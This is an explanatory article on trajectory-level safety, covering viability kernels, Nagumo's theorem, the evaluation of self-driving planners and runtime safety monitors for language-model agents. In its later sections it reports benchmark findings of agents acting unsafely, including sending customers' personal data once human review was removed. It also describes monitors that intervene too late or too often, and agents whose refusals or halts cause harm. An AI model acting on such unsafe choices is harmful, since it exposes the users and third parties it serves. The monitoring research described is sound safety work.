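# Trajectory-level safety and shrinking safe sets in the control of interactive autonomous systems

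## What are states, feedback loops and failure sets?

A system has trajectory-level safety if it avoids disaster throughout its operation. A system that acts repeatedly can reach disaster through steps that each look harmless, and the last chance to prevent it often passes well before anything looks wrong. The idea comes from safety-critical control, a branch of control theory, the engineering discipline of steering machines and processes by measuring what they do. Engineers developed the theory for aircraft, power systems and robots. More recently, researchers have applied it to chatbots and to software agents that use large language models (programs that generate text) to buy things, move files or send payments for their users.

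*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a car approaching stopped traffic. Pressing the accelerator causes no collision at that instant, but the car may then collide a few moments later however hard it brakes. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 8 m/s each second, and the last stationary car is 45 m ahead.

### The state and the model

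The state of a system is the set of variables that, together with future actions and disturbances, is enough to determine how the system evolves. Åström and Murray (2006), in the textbook *Feedback Systems*, trace the notion to Newton's mechanics, in which the planets' present positions and velocities are enough to predict their motion, with no knowledge of their past. The car's state must include its speed as well as the gap, because 45 m is ample at 5 m/s and much less so at 20 m/s. These two variables are enough as long as nothing else about the car affects how it moves. If the brakes fade as they heat up, the state must also include their temperature. A memoryless system, which Chen contrasts with a dynamic one in the lecture slides *Modeling*, has no state to track because its output depends only on the present input.

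Choosing a state is harder for software. A language-model agent's transcript, which is everything it has read and written so far, could serve as the state, but it grows without limit. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, replace it with a short list of true-or-false facts that an engineer picks for the application, such as whether the agent can write to files and whether an irreversible call has already gone through. This works only if the rest of the transcript doesn't help predict what happens next once these facts are known, an assumption they test on logs.

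The action, or control input, is whatever the system can set at each step. Here it is the acceleration u, negative when the car brakes. A disturbance is any influence on the state that the system does not choose. Road grip is one: let d be the share of the requested acceleration that the tyres fail to deliver, 0 on dry asphalt and more on a slippery surface. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review that puts the main methods of safe control into one framework, write the evolution of such a system in discrete time as

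x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k)).

The index k counts time steps, x(k) is the state at step k, u(k) is the action at that step and d(k) the disturbance. The function f, the dynamics, turns these three into the next state. Actions come from a set U, which expresses physical limits such as the 8 m/s² of braking. Disturbances come from a set D, which expresses how bad the modeller believes things can get. With p for the gap, v for the speed and Δt for the length of a step in seconds, the car's version of f is two lines of school physics:

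p(k+1) = p(k) − v(k)Δt − ½(1 − d(k))u(k)Δt²

v(k+1) = v(k) + (1 − d(k))u(k)Δt

In one half-second step of full braking on a dry road, the car slows from 20 m/s to 16 m/s and travels 9 m. If the tyres deliver only half the braking, it slows to 18 m/s and travels 9.5 m.

Hsu and colleagues include wind, motor wear and modelling error among the disturbances in D, and Bajcsy, in the university lecture *Safety & Uncertainty in Human-Robot Interaction*, adds other agents. If D is wide enough, a model of this form fits any recorded history. In the extreme case, which Hsu and colleagues mention in a footnote, f(x, u, d) = d, so the disturbance alone determines the next state. Such a model is never wrong, but it is useless because no action makes any difference in it. A safety analysis therefore needs someone to commit to bounds on D, and its result holds only while disturbances stay within those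 bounds.

Physics usually comes in continuous time, and a common form there is

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

The left side is the rate at which the state changes. On the right side, f(x) is the drift, which is how the state changes without any action, and the columns of g(x) are the directions in which the action can push the state (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*). This f is a different function from the f of the discrete model, although the literature uses the same letter for both. For the car on a dry road, the state is (p, v), the drift is (−v, 0) and g is (0, 1). Without any action, the gap shrinks at the current speed and the speed stays constant. The action changes the speed directly and affects the gap only through the speed.

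Drift makes the car hard to keep safe, because no command can immediately stop it when it is moving at 20 m/s. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) contrasts systems that have inertia with systems that have no drift, such as a robot arm in a model where the joints take up any commanded velocity at once. A command of zero stops that arm, so keeping it clear of a fixed obstacle is close to trivial.

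The discrete form matches how computers issue commands, at fixed intervals, but it does not check the system between steps, and Hsu and colleagues caution that safety has to hold there too. A car travelling at 20 m/s moves 10 m in half a second, far enough to cross a cyclist's path between two steps that both register as safe.

### Policies, feedback and trajectories

A policy, usually written π, is a rule that assigns an action to the current state, or to what the system knows of the state when its sensors are noisy or blocked. Whether the policy can use new information at every step makes a large difference.

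In open-loop control, the actions do not depend on what actually happens. For example, the car's computer might work out a braking schedule once, at 45 m from the traffic, and then brake at 5 m/s² for four seconds. On a dry road the car stops after 40 m, with 5 m to spare. If the tyres lose a fifth of the braking (d = 0.2), the schedule stays the same and the car hits the traffic at 6.3 m/s. In a closed loop, each action changes the situation on which the next action is based. A closed-loop policy can begin with the same calculation and repeat it every half second from the current gap p and speed v. It requests the constant braking that would stop the car 5 m short of the traffic, v²/(2(p − 5)), up to the limit of 8 m/s², and it requests full braking once less than 5 m remains. With the same loss of braking, the car now stops about 3.5 m short of the traffic, even though the formula has no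 term for grip.

| Time | Schedule, dry road | Schedule, slippery road | Closed loop, slippery road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 45 m, 20 m/s | 45 m, 20 m/s | 45 m, 20 m/s |
| 1 s | 27.5 m, 15 m/s | 27 m, 16 m/s | 27 m, 15.9 m/s |
| 2 s | 15 m, 10 m/s | 13 m, 12 m/s | 13.5 m, 11.1 m/s |
| 3 s | 7.5 m, 5 m/s | 3 m, 8 m/s | 5.4 m, 5 m/s |
| End | stops at 5 m | collides after 3.4 s | stops at 3.5 m |

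Feedback can make a system unstable if engineers apply it badly, and it can carry sensor noise into the system's motion, according to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary on the companion site to Åström and Murray's textbook. Åström and Murray also explain that two systems in a feedback loop influence each other, so causal reasoning about either one alone is circular, and an engineer has to analyse them together.

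Substituting the policy for the action, u = π(x), turns the continuous model into dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)π(x). The right side now depends only on the state, so under mild smoothness conditions the starting state determines everything that follows. A closed loop's trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions it produces. The last column of the table shows a trajectory with the actions left out. *ProbGuard* (2025), which proposes a runtime monitor for language-model agents, defines an agent's trajectory in the same way, as a chain in which each action leads from one state of the agent and its environment to the next.

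A system is interactive when some of what it responds to also responds to it. For example, a car interacts with other drivers on a shared road, but not with stationary traffic. Leung (2024), in *Decision-Making & Control for Safe Interactive Autonomy*, shows an autonomous car and a human driver on a collision course, asks whether the car should brake, and answers that it depends. An analyst who assumes that the other driver will brake hard will call different actions safe than one who wants to guard against every reaction the driver could have to the car's moves.

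Dialogue is the less familiar case. In an example from Bajcsy and Fisac, a child who is home alone asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. The chatbot's actions are its replies. The child's actions include the next message and what the child does with a bowl and a microwave. Bajcsy and Fisac divide the state of this system into the state of the world (where the bowl is, what it is made of), the child's beliefs and intentions, and the chatbot's internal representation of the conversation. The chatbot has direct access only to the last of these, and the child's policy is unknown to it. The child's actions therefore play much the same role in the model as road grip, because the system does not choose them, but unlike grip they depend on what the chatbot has just written.

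### Failure sets and margins

The failure set F contains the states that the system must never enter. For the car, these are the states with p < 0, where the front bumper has moved past the rear bumper of the car ahead in the model. For a software agent, Baheri and Wei include the states in which a harmful call, such as one that deletes a database, has gone through and cannot be undone. For a dialogue, Bajcsy and Fisac include states in which the user has suffered physical harm, financial ruin or psychological harm. A chatbot may have no means of detecting psychological harm, so in practice they use an inferred failure set, which contains the internal states in which the AI system's own assessment is that a failure may have occurred. Any guarantee then covers real failures only to the extent that this assessment is correct.

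All states outside F make up the constraint set. Hsu and colleagues warn against calling these the safe states. After three seconds of the slippery-road schedule, the gap is 3 m and the car is moving at 8 m/s. The car hasn't hit anything, so the state is in the constraint set. But stopping from 8 m/s takes 4 m even with full braking on a dry road, so a collision is already certain. The states from which some policy can still avoid failure forever form a smaller set, the viability kernel.

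A margin function ℓ assigns each state a number that is negative exactly in the failure set and measures how close the state is to it. For the car, ℓ(x) = p is enough. A common general choice is the signed distance, which is the distance to F for states outside it and minus the distance to the nearest state outside F for states inside. Hsu and colleagues count a margin of zero as outside the failure set, as we do here, while Bajcsy's lecture counts it as failure. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give the example of a shopping assistant that must keep its user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living, where the margin is the balance minus that cost. They stress that the margin refers to outcomes in the world, not to the text of the agent's messages. A margin measures only how close the state is to failure now, so a parked car 3 m from the traffic has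 the same margin as the doomed car.

The safety requirement is then short:

x(k) ∉ F for every k ≥ 0, or equivalently ℓ(x(k)) ≥ 0 for every k ≥ 0.

Hsu and colleagues justify requiring safety at every future step by the fact that a mission usually lasts longer than the period a robot can plan and predict. If the requirement lapsed at the end of that period, the robot could arrive there in a state from which it cannot avoid failure. A finite version can be enough for short tasks with a clear end, and Baheri and Wei bound the probability of reaching a failure within a fixed number of steps. When there are disturbances, a robust requirement must hold for every sequence of disturbances from D, while a probabilistic one must hold with probability at least 1 − δ for some small δ. Because nobody can check infinitely many steps one by one, proofs rely on finding a set of states outside F that some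 policy never lets the system leave. Control barrier functions are one way to describe such a set.

Safety in this sense differs from stability, the older concern of control theory, which usually means that a system settles at a target and returns there after a disturbance. A stable cruise control can hold 20 m/s perfectly and still drive into the traffic ahead, while a car can wander around an empty car park without ever settling or hitting anything. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that a set to which the system reliably returns is also one that it does not leave. If that set contains no failures, a proof of stability therefore also proves safety.

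The safety requirement also differs from a check on one output because it applies to every state in the sequence. According to Pandya and colleagues, most guardrails for AI systems still check a single action or piece of text. All three runs in the table begin with the same command, to brake at 5 m/s², but one ends in a collision, so a check on that command alone cannot give the right result for all three. Similarly, suppose the shopping assistant's user has a balance of $3,000 and living costs of $2,000 a month, and the assistant places five orders of $250. The first four leave the margin at zero or above, but the fifth takes it to −$250, even though its text may match the first order word for word. Blocking an output does not guarantee safety either, because the drift continues in the meantime. At 20 m/s, a car whose controller refuses to act for one second gets 20 m closer to the traffic.

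## Why can safety not be judged one output at a time?

Checking each output separately works when the output itself is harmful, as with working instructions for a nerve agent. For example, a filter can scan a message for forbidden content before the user sees it. Such checks can fail in four ways when a system acts repeatedly.

### Four reasons

A system can take an action that breaks no rule at the time but makes a later failure unavoidable. In Bajcsy and Fisac's popcorn example, suppose the chatbot tells the child to put the corn in any bowl and microwave it. That sentence contains nothing a filter for harmful content would block. But the child picks up a metal bowl, and metal in a microwave can start a fire. A safe reply would specify a microwave-safe bowl. The chatbot could correct itself in its next message, but by then the child may be in the kitchen, so the first reply may have been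 the last chance to prevent the accident.

For the car, the moment is easier to identify. At 20 m/s on a dry road it needs 25 m to stop, so a 35 m gap leaves 10 m to spare. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second, the gap shrinks to 24.75 m and the speed rises to 21 m/s, from which the car needs 27.6 m to stop. It has not hit anything yet, but even if it brakes fully from then on, it will hit the traffic at 6.7 m/s.

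Whether an output does harm also depends on the state. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language-model agents respond to risk, starts from a task in which the user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. In one version the computer is running a video editor, and in the other it is running an intensive-care monitor. The agent can issue the same command in both versions, but it may lose the user some unsaved work in the first and lead to a patient's death in the second.

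A policy's outputs also change its later inputs. If a driving policy steers slightly too far to the left, its next view of the road will be from further left. If it was trained on recordings of people who keep to the middle of their lane, its training data contains few examples of that view, and its next error may be larger. Language-model agents have the same problem, because their inputs include their own earlier messages and the results of their own commands. An error rate measured on inputs that resulted from someone else's behavior may therefore not hold when the policy's own outputs affect its inputs.

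Finally, withholding an output also has consequences. If the chatbot refuses to talk about microwaves, the child may choose a bowl alone. An agent that halts halfway through moving a customer database may leave two incomplete copies behind, so stopping is a safe fallback only in some systems. Bajcsy and Fisac conclude that a safeguard must detect unsafe inputs and also determine how to respond to them.

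### How errors accumulate

Suppose that a system fails with probability 0.001 at each step and that the steps are independent. The probability of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is then

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63.

To bring this risk down to 1%, the failure rate per step would have to be about 0.00001, a hundred times lower. False alarms add up in the same way. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless step in a hundred will interrupt about 63% of harmless 100-step tasks.

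If failures are independent, the chance of failure at each step is 0.001 regardless of what happens at the other steps, but failures often cluster. If one task in a thousand gives the agent a corrupted file that makes it fail at every step, the average failure rate per step is still 0.001, but only 0.1% of tasks contain a failure. At the other extreme, if every 1,000-step task contains exactly one failure at a random step, the average rate is again 0.001, but every task fails. The same rate per step can therefore mean that anywhere from 0.1% to 100% of 1,000-step tasks fail.

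Feedback creates a dependence of its own, because one error can put the system in a state where further errors are more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost a policy that learns by copying an expert. Let ε be the probability that the learned policy errs in the states that the expert visits, let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 (good) and 1 (bad). After its first error, the policy may be in a state that the expert never visits. The measured ε says nothing about how it behaves there, so in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. A first error at step t has a probability of about ε and can cost up to T − t + 1. Adding this up over all steps gives an expected extra cost of about

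ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

This grows with the square of T. The theorem's bound, εT², is twice as large for long tasks because it also covers policies whose errors come mostly at the start. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the total would be εT, which grows in proportion to T. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that total would be 0.1 instead of about 5.

The quadratic cost is a worst case that arises when the policy fails to recover. If the policy always returned to familiar states within u steps, the extra cost would be at most about uεT, which is linear in T again. A car that drifts within a wide lane can recover in a second or two, but an agent that has deleted the only copy of a file cannot recover, however well it behaves afterwards.

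### Driving on recordings and in simulation

Research on self-driving cars directly tests whether scores on single outputs predict behaviour over a trajectory. In open-loop evaluation, engineers show a planner (the program that decides where the car should go) recorded traffic and compare its plan with what the human driver did, but the plan never moves the car. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner drives a simulated car and must deal with the results of its own decisions.

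Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. They used 1,118 scenarios, each simulated for 15 seconds. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The open-loop score measures how far a plan departs from the human driver's path over eight seconds. The closed-loop score rewards progress, comfort and distance from danger, and it usually drops to zero for a scenario in which the car causes a collision.

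| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, others replay their recorded paths | Closed loop, others react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car-following rule | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based, with forecasts) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed plus a learned part) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's own path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner in the study. It is a small neural network that receives the route's centre line and the car's recent motion, but no information about other vehicles. In one scenario it was extrapolating its own errors after half a second, and it eventually left the road. The car-following rule, which is over twenty years old, matched the human's path poorly but drove much better. When Dauner and colleagues cut the rule's maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 m/s², its open-loop score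 rose from 38 to 48, while its score among reacting traffic fell from 77 to 54.

A higher open-loop score does not always mean better driving. The learned part of PDM-Hybrid doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing the driving score, because it alters only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead and the simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds. A replayed human path is a perfect plan by the open-loop measure, and it works well as long as everyone else repeats what they did when it was recorded. Once the others react, it loses 14 points because a replay cannot respond to them.

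Accumulating errors explain only part of this disagreement. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey, points out that open-loop scores also penalise valid alternatives, such as choosing a different lane from the human driver. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which reports tests of several planners on nuPlan, cautions that the simulation may also unfairly favour the rule-based planner, because the simulated traffic follows much the same car-following rule as that planner.

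*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested planners in traffic whose vehicles had learned from real drivers instead of following rules. On a set of difficult scenarios, PDM-Closed's score fell from 75 to 67, while PlanTF, a planner that imitates human drivers, rose from 60 to 73 and overtook it. A closed-loop score therefore depends on both the policy and the model of other road users.

Newer open-loop scores do better by measuring something other than distance from the human's path. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compared 83 planners and found almost no correlation between distance-based scores and closed-loop ones. A score that simulates the planned movement and checks it for collisions, lane departures and progress accounted for about 70% of the variation in closed-loop results. Adding a second stage, which tests the planner in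 states that its own first plan would have led to, raised this to 80%. In this stage, the planner plans again from positions around where the human driver ended up after four seconds, using camera images generated before the test. The positions nearest the end of its first plan count most.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, reached a similar result from published scores. Across seven methods, distance from the human's path had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving performance. Across eight methods, a safety-aware score of the kind Cao and colleagues used had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance (1 would mean identical rankings). One exception was SafeDrive, which ranked third of the eight on recordings, with the best collision and lane-keeping scores, but fifth in simulation. Wang and colleagues attribute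 the drop to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say the scoring protocol they used reports slow driving separately, so the cause remains unclear.

The relationship between open-loop performance and closed-loop driving looks weaker for models that interpret both images and text. In *DriveHierarchy* (2026), the rank correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.66 for the most basic open-loop tasks, 0.60 for tasks that require putting a scene together, and 0.42 for higher-level reasoning. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate predictions of how other road users will move did not always lead to better driving, and in some cases models with up to 86% fewer parameters drove as well or better.

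*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. In a series of models of one design, trained with increasing amounts of computing power, closed-loop failures fell steadily, much as open-loop errors did, and the paper concludes that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. This is compatible with the other results, which mostly compare different designs. A better open-loop score may well identify the better of two versions of the same planner, but it is a much weaker guide to which of two unrelated planners will drive more safely.

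The 2023 results are also out of date as evidence that learned planners drive badly. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) includes newer planners in its scores for the same 1,118 scenarios with reacting traffic. PDM-Open scores 54, the learned planner FlowDrive scores 85, and GIGAFLOW, which learned through interaction and reward, scores 94, slightly above PDM-Closed's 92.

### Judging whole runs of software agents

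Evaluations of software agents have also moved from single messages to whole trajectories. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents small models that read everything an agent did, including its tools' results, and label the trajectory safe or unsafe. A trajectory counts as unsafe if any step is. The main test, ATBench, has 1,000 trajectories, 497 of them unsafe, with an average of nine turns each. A version with 4 billion parameters labelled 72.4% of the trajectories correctly and a variant of it 78.4%, compared with 73.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Models built to screen text did much worse. LlamaGuard4 labelled 58.1% correctly, when calling every trajectory safe would have scored 50.3%, and Qwen3-Guard caught only two of the unsafe trajectories.

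Judging a trajectory only after it ends is too late to prevent irreversible harm. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) trains a monitor to decide before each action whether the agent should continue, ask the user or stop. For every unsafe trajectory in the training data, a language model marked three points: the step at which the risk first becomes visible, the step at which the agent violates its policy, and the last step at which intervening still prevents the harm. Training penalises the monitor for intervening too late, but also for intervening before the risk is visible. A monitor that intervenes as soon as an agent reads personal data, for example, would also block a report that the agent has permission to write.

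On 1,260 unsafe trajectories, the larger of their two monitors first intervened at the last step where the harm could be prevented in 29.3% of cases. It intervened later or not at all in 10.9%, and earlier in the rest. Across all five benchmarks, it also interrupted about a quarter of the safe trajectories. Two monitors designed for whole trajectories, one of them apparently an earlier version of AgentDoG, missed fewer harms but interrupted 58.7% and 65.3% of the safe trajectories. A trajectory counts as interrupted if the monitor intervenes at any step, so every extra step is another chance for a false alarm. The test replays recorded trajectories, a weakness familiar from the driving research. It therefore assumes that intervening at the marked step would have prevented the harm, and does not show what the agent or the user would have done next.

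Shang and colleagues test how an agent behaves when it can no longer fulfil a request safely. They cut recorded trajectories off at a decision point and have the model choose the next action. Many of their 1,249 test cases come in pairs with the same goal. In one case, some available action fulfils the request safely, while in the other, every action that fulfils it causes harm, so the agent has to refuse, ask or propose something else. The strongest models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted unsafely in 5.4–7.4% of cases where the request could be fulfilled safely and 26.8–40.0% of cases where it could not. For most of the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), the ranges were 12.0–21.5% and 57.9–82.6%.

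A benchmark made up only of cases with a safe path would make all of these models look much safer than they are, and one with no such cases would give a high score to a model that refuses everything. Small changes of state also affected safety. When Shang and colleagues removed the chance for someone to review an action before it took effect, 45 of 86 previously safe responses became unsafe. In one scenario, models that had withheld customers' personal data sent the same data once the user had approved the sharing in advance and gone offline. But the test covers only the next decision, so it does not measure how errors build up over a full run.

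Even a complete run is only one sample. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to a different trajectory tomorrow. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, therefore search the tree of trajectories that an agent could produce and calculate a safety score:

S = (total probability of the safe trajectories) / (total probability of all trajectories considered).

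The search leaves out trajectories that are much less likely than a typical one of the same length, and the evaluator chooses the cut-off. A score of 1 means that every trajectory above the cut-off is safe. Lin and colleagues tried this on 72 prompts with four older open models. On some prompts, all four models had behaved safely in the ordinary test, where they always chose the most likely next word. Llama-3.1 70B averaged only 0.88 on these prompts, which means that about 12% of the probability led to unsafe behaviour. The figures are estimates, since the search has a time limit and another language model judges the outcomes.

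### Could a better check at each step be enough?

Lin and colleagues' method also scores every unfinished trajectory, using the probability-weighted average of the scores of its possible continuations. This suggests an objection to the argument so far. The four reasons count against checks that examine an output without its context. But a check that uses the current state and scores the possible futures after an action could catch the cases of the metal bowl, the intensive-care monitor and the car's half-second of acceleration, while still working one step at a time.

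Checking one action at a time can guarantee safety if the check uses the viability kernel. Let F be the failure set and V the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can avoid F under every sequence of disturbances. In state x, the check allows an action u only if the next state f(x, u, d) lies in V for every disturbance d in D. A system that starts in V therefore stays in V and never enters F. Every state in V has at least one allowed action, since a state without one would not belong to V. A more permissive check cannot give the same guarantee, because it could let the system leave V, and from outside V no policy can avoid F under every sequence of disturbances.

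Adding memory to the state can handle limits on totals, such as the shopping assistant's budget. Suppose an agent may reveal at most three personal details about a customer, because a fourth would identify the person, and each of its messages reveals one. A check based only on the current message would pass the fourth. If the state also records n, the number of details revealed so far, and all states with n > 3 are in the failure set, the fourth message leads straight to a failure and the check blocks it.

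In the same way, any rule about the past can become a rule about the state, if necessary by storing the entire history. But each added yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, so 30 such facts give more than a billion. A counter also doesn't remove the need to look ahead. A state with n = 3 is still within the limit, but it is already outside V if the agent has to reveal one more detail to complete a legally required step.

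So a check at each step is enough if someone has found V or a smaller safe set inside it. Lin and colleagues' score cannot establish whether an agent is in V, because it estimates what will happen if the agent continues as usual, whereas V depends on the best policy available. An agent heading for certain failure under its current policy may still be in V if another policy could take over in time.

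Practical checks often replace V with a short forecast. Le Large and colleagues combine two driving planners and reject any plan predicted to cause a collision within two seconds. If both planners' proposals fail, the car brakes at 8 m/s². Each planner alone had 25 at-fault collisions, while the combined system had 16, so even a simple check helps. But a two-second forecast is long enough only up to a certain speed. Suppose the running example's car plans to hold its speed as it approaches the stopped traffic. At 20 m/s, the check first rejects the plan at a gap of about 40 m, and the car needs only 25 m to stop. At 40 m/s (144 km/h), the plan still passes at 80 m, although the car already needs 100 m. With this braking, each extra second of forecast raises the highest safe speed by 16 m/s, so no fixed forecast is long enough for every speed. The car's stopping distance is easy to calculate,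 but whether a chatbot's state belongs to V depends on what the child might do next.

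## From which states can failure still be avoided?

For the braking car, a few lines of algebra give the viability kernel. A computer can find it numerically for other systems with up to about six variables, but engineers have to approximate it for larger ones.

### Safe sets and the largest one

In the definition that Hsu and colleagues use, a safe set has two properties. It contains no failures, and it is controlled-invariant, which means that some policy can keep the system inside it. Formally, a set Ω is controlled-invariant if there is a policy π such that

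f(x, π(x), d) ∈ Ω for every state x in Ω and every disturbance d in D.

The condition covers only one step, but it applies again in the next state, so the system stays in Ω forever.

Small safe sets are easy to find. For example, the states in which the car is parked form a safe set, because a parked car can stay parked. But Hsu and colleagues note that customers may return a robot that never does anything. A set can also fail the test even though the car could avoid a collision from every state in it. One example is the set of all states with a gap of at least 1 m and a speed of at most 4 m/s. The car needs only 1 m to stop from 4 m/s, so it can avoid a collision from any of these states. But if it is 1 m away and moving at 4 m/s, it has to come closer than 1 m while it stops, so no policy keeps it in the set.

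The union of any safe sets is also safe, because a system in any one of them can follow that set's policy. The union of all safe sets is therefore the largest safe set, called the viability kernel or maximal safe set. Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that every safe set lies inside the kernel, and the kernel lies inside the constraint set. The overlap of two safe sets may not be safe. For example, a driver who can avoid one obstacle only by steering left and another only by steering right cannot avoid both.

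### The kernel of the braking car

Let a be the hardest braking the car can manage. Under full braking, its speed after t seconds is v − at, so it stops after v/a seconds. In that time it covers

v(v/a) − ½a(v/a)² = v²/(2a).

At 20 m/s with braking of 8 m/s², this is 400/16 = 25 m.

If the gap is at least v²/(2a), the car can brake fully, stop in time and stay parked. If the gap is smaller, no policy helps. Whatever the car does, its speed after t seconds is at least v − at, so it covers at least v²/(2a) before it stops. For a car that does not reverse, the kernel therefore consists of exactly the states with

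p ≥ v²/(2a).

The minimum gap grows with the square of the speed, so the edge of the kernel is a parabola on a chart of gap against speed. A car between this parabola and the line p = 0 has not crashed yet but will.

### Nagumo's condition

Most systems' motion can't be solved by hand like this, and checking a candidate set by following every possible trajectory would never finish. Mitio Nagumo proved in 1942 that checking the velocities on the set's boundary is enough. *On a generalization of the Nagumo–Brezis theorem* (Eftekharinasab and Horidko, 2024) describes his result as the first necessary and sufficient condition for a set to be invariant. Bony and Brezis rediscovered it independently around 1970.

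Consider first a system without a choice of action, dx/dt = f(x), and a closed set K. Aubin (2018), in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, states the theorem in terms of the contingent cone T_K(x), which contains the directions in which a point can set off from x without immediately leaving K. Under mild conditions on f, a trajectory can stay in K forever from every starting point in K if and only if

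f(x) ∈ T_K(x) for every x in K.

Inside K every direction belongs to the cone, so the condition matters only on the boundary, where the velocity must not point out of the set. Suppose that K consists of the states with h(x) ≥ 0 for some smooth function h whose gradient ∇h is not zero on the boundary. The condition then becomes

∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0.

The left side is the rate at which h changes along the motion, so h must not be falling when it reaches zero.

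A controlled system has a set of possible velocities in each state, one for each action. *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory* (Aubin and Cellina, 1982) extends the theorem to this case, where at least one of the available velocities must lie in the cone at every boundary state.

For the car, let h = p − v²/(2a). The gap changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate u, so

dh/dt = −v − (v/a)u = −(v/a)(a + u).

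With full braking, u = −a, this is zero, and with gentler braking it is negative. The kernel therefore passes the test, but a moving car on its edge can stay inside only by braking fully. The constraint set, for which h = p, fails the test because dh/dt = −v, which is negative at any speed above zero, whatever action the car takes.

The theorem guarantees only that some trajectory stays in K. Aubin distinguishes this from the stronger property that all trajectories stay in K. The two differ when several trajectories can start from the same point. Take the equation dx/dt = 2√x for positive x and dx/dt = 0 otherwise, and let K be the numbers less than or equal to zero. At x = 0 the velocity is zero, so K satisfies the theorem's condition. The constant solution x(t) = 0 stays in K, but x(t) = t² is also a solution, and it leaves K immediately. Derajić's invariance result for safety filters rules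 out such cases by requiring a policy that does not change too abruptly from one state to the next.

Nagumo's theorem became the foundation of viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began to develop in 1976. Aubin and Cellina originally had economies and evolving populations in mind, not machines. Optimal control, the usual approach at the time, assumes a decision maker who knows the future and chooses the best trajectory once and for all. An evolving population has no such planner and no goal, but it must stay within certain limits to survive. Aubin and Cellina link this to Democritus's saying that everything in the universe is due to chance and necessity. In their mathematics, the range of possible velocities represents chance and the limits represent necessity.

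### States past saving

Robotics arrived at the same boundary by defining the states from which a collision is unavoidable. *Inevitable collision states*, which introduced the term, defines them as states from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle (2020) gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 m from a wall. With the running example's brakes, it would need 48 m to stop. LaValle's region includes states already in collision, so when there are no disturbances it is everything outside the viability kernel.

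The shape of this region is hard to guess when a system can move in more than one dimension. A car too close to a small obstacle to brake in time may still be able to swerve around it. LaValle also imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a cave of winding corridors. If it cannot turn around or get through, every state inside the cave belongs to the region, and so do the states outside from which it can no longer avoid the entrance. Moving obstacles add further difficulty. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* adapts a kernel algorithm to them and achieves unlimited safety in two special cases, but concludes that such safety is not possible in general.

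Outside the kernel, good control can delay failure but not prevent it. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) states that a trajectory that leaves the kernel fails within a finite time. The kernel can also be empty, as it is for a drone that must stay airborne forever but cannot recharge. Aubin proves that if the constraint set is closed and bounded and its kernel is empty, there is a longest possible survival time. For the drone, this is its flight time on a full battery. When the kernel is empty, a requirement with a time limit is more useful than one that must hold forever.

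Failure outside the kernel is inevitable only if the model has no disturbances. Suppose that road conditions may reduce braking by up to a fifth. The guaranteed deceleration is then only 6.4 m/s², and a car travelling at 20 m/s needs a gap of at least 31.25 m to be inside the kernel. A car with a 28 m gap is outside it, but can still stop with 3 m to spare if the road is dry.

### Finding the kernel by elimination

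The kernel can be found without any formula by deleting hopeless states until none are left. Let S₀ be the constraint set. In each round, keep only the states that have an action leading back into the current set:

S(i+1) = {x in S(i) : f(x, u) is in S(i) for some action u}.

With disturbances, the same action must lead back into S(i) for every d in D. Stop when a round deletes nothing.

In a simplified version of the car example, the speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step the car can change its speed by at most one, and the gap then shrinks by the new speed. A negative gap means a collision. The table gives the smallest gap at each speed from which the car can still avoid a collision.

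| Speed | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

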